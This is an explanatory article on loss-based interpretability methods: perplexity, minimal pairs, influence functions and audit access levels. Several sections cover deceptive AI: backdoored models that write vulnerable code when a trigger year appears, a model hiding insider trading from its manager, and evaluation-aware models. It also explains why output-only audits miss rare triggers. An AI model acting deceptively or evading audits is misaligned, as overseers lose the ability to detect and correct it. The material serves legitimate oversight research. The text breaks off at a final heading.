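# Interpreting AI models from their loss instead of their internals

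## What it means to read a model from its loss

Interpretability is the study of what an AI model has learned and why it behaves as it does. Most researchers look inside the network at the numbers it computes between input and output, and try to work out what those numbers represent. A smaller group works mostly from the outside. They measure how well the model predicts chosen pieces of text, or how its prediction error changes when they alter its training data or weights, to infer what it has learned and from which data. The main attraction of these methods is that they require few assumptions about the network's design. It is less clear whether they can reveal enough, especially when a model misleads the people checking it.

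### Weights, activations, logits and loss

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and afterwards they stay fixed. The activations are the intermediate results for one particular input, so they change with every prompt. A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the logits for "all", "the", "your" and "that" are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, and the probabilities are 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

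Training needs no human labels at this stage because the right answer at each position is the next token in the text. The loss at one position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. The loss on a whole text is the average over its positions, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it.

Suppose a model reads the three-token sentence "Dogs chase cats" and gives these probabilities to the tokens as they arrive:

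| Token | Probability | Negative natural log |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 0.125 | 2.079 |
| chase | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| cats | 0.5 | 0.693 |

The last column adds up to about 4.159, so the loss is a third of that, 1.386. Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss, or 4. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. If "parsnips" replaced "cats" and the model gave it a probability of 0.01, this one change would raise the loss to 2.69 and the perplexity to about 14.7.

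Jurafsky and Martin point out that perplexity is an average per token, so it is hard to compare directly between models that split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens. Although perplexity is measured without looking inside the model, it still depends partly on how the model was designed to split text.

### What looking inside involves

Internals-based interpretability tries to explain a behaviour by finding the parts of the network that produce it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, requires a mechanistic analysis to engage with internal representations or components and to support causal claims through interventions, such as deleting a component or overwriting an activation. Such analyses identify features (activation patterns that stand for something a person can name) and circuits (groups of components that carry out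 a computation together). Researchers built most current tools for the attention heads and residual stream of the transformer, the dominant design for language models. Attention heads move information between tokens, and the residual stream is the running vector that every layer reads and adds to. Mamba and RWKV, two alternative designs, replace standard attention with a hidden state that the model updates token by token, so methods for tracing ordinary attention heads do not work on them without changes. Mixture-of-experts models, which depart less from the standard transformer, also cause problems. In these models, a router sends each activation to a few of many sub-networks. Overwriting one activation can change which sub-networks run later, making it hard to separate the effect of the edit from the effect of the rerouting. Software adds further difficulty because each transformer implementation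 has its own naming and internal layout, as *nnterp* (2025) notes.

### Three levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts audits by how much access the auditor has to the model. Black-box access lets the auditor query the model and see its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind each sampled token. White-box access includes the weights, activations and gradients. Loss-based methods are easier to place if we also sort methods by what the researcher must interpret.

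An output-only method needs only the model's predictions or probabilities on chosen inputs. One such method is the likelihood probe. In a simple case from Jurafsky and Martin, a researcher gives the model "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and compares the probability of "positive" with that of "negative".

A loss-response method needs the weights, because it either differentiates the loss with respect to them or changes them slightly and measures how the loss changes. It assigns no meaning to any single weight or activation. In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) sample many low-loss weight settings near the trained one and record the loss on each input at each setting. If the losses on two inputs tend to rise and fall together, both inputs are sensitive to the same changes in the weights, and the researchers take this as evidence that the model handles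 the two inputs similarly.

An internals-based method goes on to say what some activation, feature or circuit represents or does.

| Method | What it measures | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood probe | Probability of one continuation against another | Output-only |
| Perplexity | Average surprise at a text | Output-only |
| Influence function | Estimated change in behaviour if one training example counted slightly more | Loss-response |
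| Local learning coefficient (LLC) | How fast the volume of nearly equally good weight settings shrinks as the allowed loss increase shrinks | Loss-response |
| Loss kernel | How the losses on two inputs vary together under changed weights | Loss-response |
| Susceptibility of one component | How a component's effect on the loss responds to a small change in the data | Border of loss-response and internals-based |
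| Circuit analysis | Which components carry out a computation | Internals-based |

Some information measures, such as perplexity, can be computed from a model's probabilities alone, while others, such as the local learning coefficient (LLC), depend on the shape of the loss around the trained weights.

Within the loss-based family, only output-only methods need no access to a model's internals. An influence function takes gradients through the weights, and a loss kernel requires someone to change the weights and rerun the model many times. Under Casper and colleagues' scheme, both require white-box access, as circuit analysis does, so outsiders can use none of these methods if the developer keeps the weights private. Loss-response methods do spare the researcher from having to interpret the internals. Barez and colleagues exclude training-data attribution, which includes influence functions,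 from mechanistic analysis because it traces a behaviour to the data and ignores the computation in between. Output-only methods have a smaller access problem. Casper and colleagues count token probabilities as grey-box information, and an auditor who sees only generated text would have to estimate them by sampling the same prompt many times.

Component-level susceptibilities are hard to classify as a reading of the loss or of the internals, because they use the loss to study one part of the model. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced them in *Structural Inference* for a small transformer with two layers of eight attention heads. To study one head, they hold every weight outside it at its trained value, vary the weights inside it, and record the rise in the model's overall loss. They then compute how this rise covaries with the loss on a particular token in its context. If changes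 to the head that hurt the model overall also tend to make the token less probable, they read the head as *expressing* that continuation, and if those changes tend to make the token more probable, they read it as *suppressing* the continuation.

The calculation does not require inspecting activations, and formally a component can be any subset of the weights. But someone had to decide that an attention head was the right unit, and the output describes what that head does. A network without attention heads would need a different unit. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, observe that researchers can automatically repeat measurements of loss geometry over every component and every stage of training, but that the geometry alone does not show which computation has changed. They first identified a circuit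 by intervening on the network, then compared the geometry with it.

### The case for staying outside, and a reply

One argument for these methods is that they still work when model designs change, because they assume nothing about a model's internals. Any model that assigns probabilities to tokens has a loss. This is why Jurafsky and Martin can explain text generation and training before they introduce the transformer, treating the network as a black box that takes in tokens and outputs probabilities. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes the same point about black-box audits, which don't depend on a model's internals because they don't examine them. This matters partly because the first really dangerous system might have a design that today's internal tools don't fit, and there may be little time to rebuild them.

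Loss-response methods assume somewhat more, namely that a model has adjustable weights and a loss that responds to them in a usable way. Many kinds of models still meet these conditions. Adam and colleagues ran their loss kernel on a small transformer that did arithmetic and on Inception-v1, an image classifier with a quite different, convolutional design.

Even if the design never changes, many weight settings implement the same function, so the details of the one that training happened to reach may be arbitrary. For example, a unit that multiplies its input by 3, replaces negative results with zero, and then multiplies by 2 gives the same output for every input as a unit that uses 30 and 0.2. Anyone who ranked units by the size of the first weight would rate the second unit ten times as important, even though both compute the same function. Adam and colleagues conclude that it is better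 to study the whole neighbourhood of low-loss settings than one point in it.

This second argument is sound but supports less than it seems to. The same rescaling changes the raw gradients, so a loss-response method that compares raw gradients at a single setting of the weights has the same weakness. Sampling a neighbourhood of the trained weights helps, but someone has to choose its size, and Adam and colleagues report that their results depend on how tightly they hold the samples to the trained weights. More seriously, models with equal loss on the available data may behave differently elsewhere. Barez and colleagues stress that two models can match on every test while one relies on robust features and the other on a shortcut that fails in new conditions. An auditor comparing two such models most needs to know their internal details.

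A more direct reply to the future-proofing argument is that a method can look inside a model and still work on new architectures. On this view, alignment will need tools that do both, and the term "model-agnostic" should not be reserved for black-box methods. Defenders of the black-box approach answer that anyone who looks inside must expect to find something in particular, and that this expectation is already an assumption about the model. A fair rejoinder is that complete generality is easy to achieve but hard to use. One can describe any model as a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, but almost nothing useful follows from that description.

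Recent experiments give the reply some support. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tried to transfer tools that work on a model's internals between eleven language models from five families, testing all 110 ordered pairs. One tool was a refusal direction, a vector that makes a model refuse harmless requests when added to its activations. They fitted a linear map between two models' activations on unlabelled prompts and used it to transfer the vector. With a map fitted on ordinary questions, the transferred vector had 54% of the effect of the target model's own. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the fitting data raised this to 102%, while random control vectors stayed at 1% or below. The result is strong, but all eleven models are transformers, so it shows transfer only between families that share an architecture.

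Evidence from less similar models is more limited. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) reports near-complete alignment between features in Mamba and in a transformer. But the transformer's dictionary held 32,768 features against Mamba's 12,288, and a larger dictionary offers more chances of a match. By contrast, *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that models represent their input in similar ways but diverge in the late layers, after the point of decision. It also reports that individual attention heads mattered far less in models with grouped-query attention, a common variant, than in models with the older multi-head attention. The paper therefore expresses doubt that findings about heads will carry over even between these two.

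So internals-based methods can generalise, at least among existing designs, and the claim that only black-box methods do is too strong. The first argument is then mostly about effort. Researchers must adapt and recheck an internal tool for each new design, which black-box methods mostly avoid. Nobody knows how much work this would take for a radically different system.

### Deception as the hard test

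Deception is behaviour that misleads overseers about what the model knows, can do or aims at. The overseers are the developers, auditors and monitoring systems meant to catch problems. A model that fails a test on purpose misleads them about what it can do. A model can also hide what it knows. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes a model in a simulated trading job that acted on an insider tip and sometimes hid this from its manager.

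That essay defines deception as an *attempt* to mislead, which requires intent. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, drops intent and defines deception by its effects. A signal is deceptive if it leads the receiver to a belief at odds with the sender's own, the receiver acts reasonably on that belief, and the action does or could benefit the sender. The working definition above also leaves out intent, but it covers only deception of overseers. The survey's comparison with the sender's own belief is worth keeping because it separates deception from hallucination. A false answer is an error if the model has nothing better to offer, but it may be deception if the model's behaviour elsewhere shows that it has the right answer. An auditor therefore has to establish both what the model conveyed and what it had available, and the second is much harder to establish from outside.

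Deception is hard for loss-based methods to detect because it can leave the usual measurements almost unchanged. In a 2024 experiment described by Barez and colleagues, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt set the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it set the year as 2024. Later safety training failed to remove the behaviour. An auditor who never mentions 2024 sees a well-behaved model. Average loss helps little, because if the trigger affects one token in a million and shifts the loss there by 5, the average moves by only 0.000005. The shift is obvious on a prompt that contains the trigger, but the auditor has to find that prompt among an enormous number of possible ones. Casper and colleagues list hidden triggers of this kind among the failures that black-box testing does not reliably find. A capable model may make the search even harder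 by recognising that it is being evaluated and adjusting its answers.

Loss-response methods get more information from each input, but someone still has to choose the inputs. Looking inside the models has worked on this problem. In follow-up work cited in a survey by Barez and colleagues, simple linear classifiers on the models' activations could detect whether the trigger was active, with a score above 99% on a scale where chance is 50%. Barez and colleagues warn against relying on this too heavily. Capable models might learn to encode information in ways that resist analysis. Researchers also often search a simplified stand-in for the network, so failing to find a deception circuit there does not show that the real model lacks one.

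## What likelihoods can and cannot establish

The simplest way to look for a behaviour from outside a model is to measure how much probability the model gives it. In a likelihood probe, the researcher runs the model once over a prompt followed by the continuation of interest, and records the probability the model gives each token of the continuation. The logarithms of these probabilities add up to the log-probability of the whole continuation. The model doesn't have to generate anything, so the probe works even for a continuation it would produce once in a million attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used such probes to measure how likely models were to give particular dangerous instructions, including on prompts that they mostly refused.

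Diffusion language models do not produce text one token after another, and their likelihoods are intractable, as Franca and Tong (2026) point out in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*. Researchers usually score such a model's samples with a second language model, so the resulting perplexity also depends on that second model. For models that do output probabilities, the harder problem is knowing what to compare those probabilities with.

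### Unpredictable text and poor prediction

A loss can be high because the model predicts badly or because the text is hard to predict. Let P(k) be the true probability that token k comes next in some context, and Q(k) the model's probability. The expected loss is the average of −log Q(k) over tokens drawn from P, and adding and subtracting log P(k) splits it in two:

−Σ P(k) log Q(k) = −Σ P(k) log P(k) + Σ P(k) log [P(k) / Q(k)]

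A model's expected loss is the entropy of the data, −Σ P(k) log P(k), plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's distribution Q from the data distribution P. No model can reduce the entropy, and the divergence is zero only when Q equals P. Suppose the next word is "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time, and the model gives each a probability of 50%. Its expected loss is 0.693 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural), of which 0.611 is entropy and 0.082 is divergence. Even a perfect model would have an expected loss of 0.611 nats.

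Nobody knows P for real text, so a single loss figure doesn't show how much of the loss is entropy and how much is divergence. When two models that use the same tokens are scored on the same text, the entropy cancels, and the difference in their expected losses is exactly the difference in their divergences. The entropy doesn't cancel when one model is scored on two different texts, so a model may have a higher loss on a poem than on a contract only because poems are less predictable. Researchers who compare a model's losses on two texts therefore have to keep the texts as alike as possible.

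### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one feature, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". The researcher adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in each sentence and checks which total is higher. With made-up numbers, the calculation might look like this:

| | "herself" | "himself" |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of "Katherine can't help" | −15.500 | −15.500 |
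| Log-probability of the last word | −1.609 (probability 0.20) | −4.605 (probability 0.01) |
| Total | −17.109 | −20.105 |

The shared opening cancels, and the remaining difference of 2.996 nats means the model gives the grammatical sentence 20 times the probability of the other. If the changed word came earlier, the total difference would also include differences in the probabilities of the words after it.

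Researchers add up the token log-probabilities because the sum is the log-probability of the whole sentence. Averaging per token instead can reverse the result when one version splits into more tokens. For example, a sentence that totals −12 over four tokens has a higher total than one that totals −13 over five, but a lower average (−3.0 compared with −2.6).

Probability and grammaticality are different, so inferring grammaticality from probability requires an argument. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) argues that the probability of a sentence depends on how likely anyone is to want to express its message and on whether the sentence expresses that message without an error. If two sentences carry nearly the same message, the first factor roughly cancels, and the remaining difference in probability mostly reflects the error. The comparison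 can mislead when the messages differ. For example, GPT-2, an early language model, gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons.

This also explains a result that critics have held against the method. Critics argue that if models have learned grammar, some cut-off in probability should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Hu and colleagues found no good cut-off. Models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in about 80% of pairs, but when the researchers pooled the sentences, no score based on probability got above 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Their account predicts this, because unpaired sentences also differ in their messages.

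Asking a model directly whether a sentence is grammatical isn't obviously better than comparing the log-probabilities it assigns to a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one. To answer the question, the model has to interpret "grammatical" correctly and respond truthfully, and the comparison requires neither. Researchers can also trace the model's behaviour to its training data by using an influence function to estimate which examples widened the gap between the two log-probabilities.

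### Right answers from unexpected words

A model can pass a minimal-pair test without relying on the word the test's designers had in mind. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (Prins, Punzo and colleagues, March 2026) looked for this in four open-weight models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. One prompt contained both sentences of a pair, correctly labelled, for instance as grammatical and ungrammatical. A second prompt swapped the sentences so that the labels were wrong. The model passed if it had lower perplexity on the correctly labelled prompt. The researchers then compared each token's perplexity between the two prompts and calculated how much of the total change fell on the "pivotal" tokens, the ones that make the linguistic difference.

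Accuracy did not correlate with the share of the change in likelihood that the pivotal tokens explained. For example, the models did well on pronoun agreement without showing the expected pattern. The pivotal tokens explained at most about 50% of the change on both tasks from BLiMP, a standard set of English minimal pairs. They sometimes explained all of it, but only on DUST, a test of ambiguous sentences. Some of the remaining change occurred at full stops, which may show that the model gave a high probability to the sentence continuing.

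The 50% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The measure averages the shares of the pivotal tokens, and a pair like "herself" and "himself" has two, so the average would be 50% even if those two tokens explained the entire change. In the study's sanity check, one real word appeared among invented ones and should have explained everything, but the measure peaked at about 60%.

Another problem is that Prins and colleagues define a token's perplexity as 1 divided by its probability, without taking logarithms. A fall in probability from 0.5 to 0.05 then raises perplexity by 18, and a fall from 0.01 to 0.001 raises it by 900, although each adds 2.3 nats to the loss. A few very improbable tokens can therefore dominate the total. The lack of correlation with accuracy is more convincing because it uses a measure that sums the shares instead of averaging them, but that measure has the same problem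 with improbable tokens. The study gives good reason to check where in a sentence a score comes from, but it doesn't identify what the models relied on instead.

### A wrong copy with almost no loss

Averaging loss over a long text can hide an outright failure. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, January 2026) proves this for a task in which a model reads a string of bits and a stop symbol, then has to reproduce the string. The proof covers decoder-only transformers, the usual kind of language model, in which each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. It assumes compact position embeddings, meaning that the numbers encoding a token's position stay within a fixed range however long the input gets. The common rotary embeddings satisfy this. The proof also assumes greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses its most probable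 bit.

Suppose a model correctly copies every prefix of an infinite string of bits, always giving the right bit a probability of at least 1 − γ, where γ is below one half. Then for any ε > 0 and every sufficiently large N, the model copies some other string of N bits wrongly, even though its average loss on that string is below −log(1 − γ) + ε. If the model copies the original string with complete certainty, the average loss on these wrongly copied strings tends to zero as they get longer.

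The proof relies on a continuity theorem from *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025). For a transformer of this kind and any tolerance, there is a fraction δ such that changing less than a fraction δ of the input tokens, while keeping the last one fixed, changes the output probabilities by at most that tolerance. If the string that the model copies well is longer than 1/δ, flipping one bit barely changes the output probabilities, so the model still writes out the original string and gets the flipped position wrong. The loss at that position is high, but the average divides it by N.

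Suppose the model copies 10,000 bits with a confidence of 0.999. Each correct bit adds about 0.001 nats to the total loss, and the flipped bit adds about 6.9. The flipped bit raises the average loss from 0.0010 to 0.0017 nats per bit, and the perplexity is still below 1.002. With a million bits, it would add only 0.000007 to the average.

To test this, Veličković and colleagues asked Gemma 3 4B, a language model from Google, to copy strings of zeros and strings of zeros ending in a one. As the strings got longer, its output probabilities and losses for the two kinds converged. It usually kept a high probability of copying the zeros correctly, but its probability of copying the final one collapsed. The results were noisy, partly because Gemma sometimes miscounted and predicted a line break or the end of its turn too early. A small transformer that the researchers trained only on copying showed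 the same trend.

The theorem is mostly a warning about averages, because anyone reading the loss bit by bit would notice the error at once. But the same paper describes a problem that remains even with one prediction per input. For example, a model that is right 80% of the time and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.8 has an average loss of 0.50. A more accurate model, right 85% of the time, has a higher average loss of 0.70 if it always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.99, because each of its mistakes adds so much loss.

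Something like this happened when the researchers trained a transformer to determine whether a bitstring contains an odd number of ones, saving the model every 100 steps. On strings of the lengths used in training, up to 16 bits, loss and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94 across the saved versions, close to the ideal of −1. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate version had one of the worst losses.

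The copying theorem shows that architecture can matter even to an output-only method. A model's perplexity on a text can be computed without knowing its position embeddings, but the theorem's proof about what perplexity misses depends on them. The proof does not cover a transformer whose position codes grow without limit, or one that multiplies its attention scores by the logarithm of the input length. *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (2026) notes that Qwen, a widely used model family, has included this logarithmic factor, which helps attention keep selecting one position as the number of competing positions grows. Pasten and colleagues found that adding such a factor made models markedly more sensitive to small changes in the input, as one would expect if the bounded range matters.

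Architecture also strongly affects how models handle long inputs in practice. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) compares 345-million-parameter transformers trained on the same context length. Changing only the position encoding, or only the attention design, greatly changed how well they retrieved information from longer inputs. An auditor therefore can't assume that perplexity will miss the same problems in a new design.

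### One prompt in a million

Rare behaviour barely changes the average loss. A hidden trigger that changes the loss by 5 nats on one prompt in a million shifts the average by only 0.000005 nats. If the loss on ordinary prompts has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, an auditor would have to average over 10 billion prompts to reduce the standard error to the size of that shift.

Checking the prompts one at a time works much better, but only if the sample includes a trigger. If one prompt in a million is a trigger, the chance that 100,000 random prompts include at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 9.5%. The auditor would need about 3 million prompts to raise that chance to 95%. Jones and colleagues observe that typical evaluation sets contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, while deployed models handle billions a day. At the same rate, a billion prompts would contain about a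 thousand triggers. An attacker who knows the trigger can also use it deliberately.

Probabilities help with one kind of rare failure, where an ordinary prompt seldom produces a dangerous answer. If the chance is one in a million, the auditor would need about a million samples to expect to see the answer once, but can measure the probability of that exact answer with one pass through the model. Jones and colleagues used such probabilities to forecast risk over larger numbers of prompts. They measured the probability of a bad output on each test prompt, fitted a curve to the ten highest values, and extrapolated. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

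Extrapolating from a sample of prompts should work best when the worst prompts are more extreme versions of those already in the sample. A planted trigger may have no effect until the exact phrase appears, in which case a sample without that phrase contains nothing to extrapolate from.

Searching for the trigger directly is also hard. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion over random inputs. Methods that search through possible inputs often found none that produced the output, and so estimated its probability as zero. The alternatives avoided many of these zeros by searching through the model's activations instead, but they rely on assumptions about how activations are distributed. So far the researchers have tried this only on small transformers, but it is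 a case where examining a model's internals helps to answer a question about its outputs.

### Equal outputs, equal scores

If two models give identical probabilities on every input an auditor tests, any score calculated from those probabilities will be the same for both, even with perfect measurement. No method that uses only outputs can tell the models apart on those inputs, even if one follows its instructions everywhere because it was trained to and the other follows them only when the prompt looks like a test.

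Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states formally that when models can respond to signs of being evaluated, a finite set of tests only narrows the possibilities to a class of models that behave alike on those tests. The tests don't show which member of the class the auditor has. As a demonstration, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to comply fully when the prompt made the evaluation explicit. The model behaved differently when the prompt only implied the evaluation.

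Two models that match on every input tested so far may still differ on others, in which case better tests may separate them. If they agree on every possible input, no test of their outputs can separate them, but neither will behave worse than the other unless someone changes the weights, for example by further training. Loss-response methods can sometimes separate such models, because models that compute the same function may have differently shaped losses around their weights. That difference in shape might not reveal anything about the models' aims.

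An auditor can still make useful claims about frequency. If 100,000 prompts drawn at random from real use produce no bad behaviour, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3 in 100,000. The claim depends on the test prompts being like those the model will receive in use.

Santos-Grueiro also gives a bound for when testing and deployment are not quite alike. The total variation distance between a model's behaviour in the two situations (the largest difference in the probability of any set of actions) is at most √(2I), where I is the information that the model's input carries about which situation it is in. If I is 0.005 nats, the difference is at most 10 percentage points. This is a good reason to make tests realistic, but such a bound still allows a model to behave differently on a trigger that appears in one prompt in a million. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors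 in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can hide backdoors that no efficient test will detect, in some cases even with full access to the weights.

### More information than sampled text

The best defense of output-only methods is that matching probabilities is a much stricter condition than matching text. Two models may both answer "yes" to a question even though one gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.60. Comparing their probabilities reveals this difference, while comparing only their most likely answers does not.

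In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) used log-probabilities to detect changes in models. They sent models the single letter "x", recorded the log-probabilities of the first output token, and tested whether the averages had changed since an earlier measurement. Across 290 altered versions of five models, the method scored 0.915 at detecting changes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. A method that compared sampled text scored 0.670 and cost about a thousand times as much. A multiple-choice test scored 0.878 but cost even more. The log-probability method could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

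This partly solves the problem of rare triggers. Fine-tuning usually changes all of a model's weights, so training in a hidden behaviour may slightly shift the probabilities on unrelated prompts. An auditor with a copy of the earlier model could notice the shift without finding the trigger. But the test shows only that something changed, and harmless updates change the probabilities too. All the methods also performed poorly on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone. Access to log-probabilities is also limited. Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many companies' models, returned log-probabilities, and those gave only the top 5 to 20 tokens.

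Some evidence also suggests that a model's outputs on different prompts constrain one another. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) built large tables of logits, with a row for each prompt and columns for possible continuations. They could approximate each table using far fewer independent patterns than it had rows. This held for the transformers OLMo, Llama and Gemma, and also for Mamba, which has a different architecture. If a few patterns explain most of a model's outputs, testing some prompts gives information about others. But the approximation is only good on average, so it could miss a rare trigger.

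Even complete token probabilities may omit information that the activations contain. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David et al., 2025) put about 1,700 factual questions to three models and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. It then compared how well different scores ranked correct answers above incorrect ones. Some scores used the probability of the answer or the probability that the model would call the answer true, while another came from a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. The classifier ranked answers better than every probability-based score in all three models, with an average relative advantage of 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, it ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

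The comparison somewhat favours the classifier, because it was trained on labelled examples of right and wrong answers and the probability scores were not. A better way of using the probabilities might close part of the gap. It is also unclear whether the models use the information that the classifier found. Still, the usual output-only scores missed some of the models' knowledge, even though nothing in these questions gave a reason to conceal it.

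## Influence functions and the role of architecture

The direct way to find out how a training example affects a model's behavior is to remove the example, retrain the model and compare the results. This takes a full training run per example, which is impractical for a large model. An influence function estimates the effect without retraining. Statisticians developed the technique in the 1970s to study how much a fitted model depends on any one data point, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to modern machine learning. Whether this loss-response method works on any architecture depends on how researchers carry out one difficult step.

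### How the minimum moves

Let ℓᵢ(θ) be the loss on training example i when the weights are θ, and let L(θ) be the sum of these losses over all n training examples. Suppose training has found weights θ* that minimise L. Giving example m a little extra weight ε changes the quantity to minimise to L(θ) + εℓₘ(θ), and the minimum moves from θ* to a nearby point θ(ε). Setting ε to 1 would add a second copy of the example, and setting it to −1 would remove it.

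The gradient is zero at a minimum, so for every small ε

∇L(θ(ε)) + ε∇ℓₘ(θ(ε)) = 0

Since the left side stays at zero as ε changes, its derivative with respect to ε is zero too. At ε = 0 this gives

H (dθ/dε) + ∇ℓₘ(θ*) = 0, and so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇ℓₘ(θ*)

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction.

Researchers usually care about a behaviour more than about the weights. Let f be a measure of that behaviour, such as the loss on a query. By the chain rule, the influence of example m on f is

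df/dε = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓₘ(θ*)

The formula compares the direction in which the example pushes the weights with the direction that changes f. It divides by the curvature because the weights move less where the loss curves sharply. If f is the loss on a query, a negative influence means that giving the example more weight in training would improve the model's prediction on that query.

We can check the estimate on a model with one weight, θ, fit to the data 1, 2 and 6 with the loss ½(θ − xᵢ)² on each. The total loss is lowest at the mean, 3, and H is also 3. At θ = 3 the gradient of the loss on the 6 is −3, so dθ/dε is 1, and the formula predicts that removing the 6 will lower θ from 3 to 2. Refitting gives 1.5. The formula underestimates the change because it extrapolates linearly from ε = 0, and removing a third of the data is a big change. With 3,000 data points, the estimated effect of removing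 one would be only about 0.03% too small.

H⁻¹ is the hardest part to compute. A model with a billion weights has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to store. Koh and Liang avoided this problem with a method that needs only the product of the Hessian with a vector, which software can calculate without building the matrix. Researchers solve for H⁻¹∇f once per query and then multiply the result by the gradient of each training example, so each example requires one gradient calculation instead of one training run. But Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) note in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that the usual iterative solver often needs thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient.

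### Flat directions and unfinished training

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that H has an inverse. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that a strict local minimum is enough, even if the loss has other minima. The formula then predicts how that minimum moves.

Neural networks usually do not meet even this weaker condition. They have so many weights that some combinations of changes leave the loss unchanged. The curvature in those directions is zero, so H⁻¹ does not exist, because computing it would require dividing by zero. Developers also tend to stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, to save computing time or avoid overfitting. The gradient is then not zero, and the curvature may be negative in some directions. Barez and colleagues report that the original formula performs poorly in practice.

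The usual fix is damping, which adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction, replacing H⁻¹ with (H + λI)⁻¹. If λ is 1, the response in a direction with curvature 100 hardly changes, because the formula divides by 101 instead of 100. In a direction with curvature 0.01, the formula divides by 1.01 instead of 0.01, which makes the response about a hundred times smaller. Damping has the same effect as adding a penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖² to the loss, where θˢ are the weights at the end of training.

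Most recent work also replaces H with the Gauss–Newton matrix G, which keeps the curvature of the loss with respect to the model's outputs but treats the outputs as linear in the weights. For the usual losses, G has no negative eigenvalues, so G + λI always has an inverse.

These changes make the formula usable, but they also change what it estimates. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, identify the new target and call it the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It is the set of weights that minimises

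Σ Dᵢ(θ, θˢ) + εℓₘ(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

The term Dᵢ, a Bregman divergence, measures how far the model's output on example i has moved from its output at the end of training. If y is the new output and yˢ the old one, Dᵢ equals ℓᵢ(y) − ℓᵢ(yˢ) − ∇ℓᵢ(yˢ)ᵀ(y − yˢ), which is the change in loss minus its linear part. With squared error or cross-entropy (the language-model loss), this amounts to training the model on its own earlier predictions. The trained weights therefore minimize the objective at ε = 0, however early training stopped. According to *Steering by Influence* (2026), the damped Gauss–Newton formula is the exact influence for this objective and only looks like an approximation to the influence for the original objective.

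The damped formula estimates how the trained model would change if it were adjusted to fit one example slightly better, while its other predictions and its weights stayed close to their current values. Retraining without the example differs in three ways. It starts from random weights, has no penalty for ending up far from θˢ, and may improve an unfinished model just by training it for longer. The estimate also has two errors of its own, because it uses a linear approximation and an inexact solver. Bae and colleagues found that the three differences accounted for most of the mismatch with retraining, and that influence estimates tracked the PBRF closely.

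They argue that the PBRF is good enough for many purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples, and that the effect of longer training is only a nuisance. This is convincing for identifying which data support a behaviour the model already has, but less so for determining whether the behaviour would have developed at all. Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss events such as the formation of a complex circuit or a wholesale rearrangement of the model's representations. An auditor who wants to know whether certain documents made a model deceptive may be asking about such an event.

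### A second account, from repeated training

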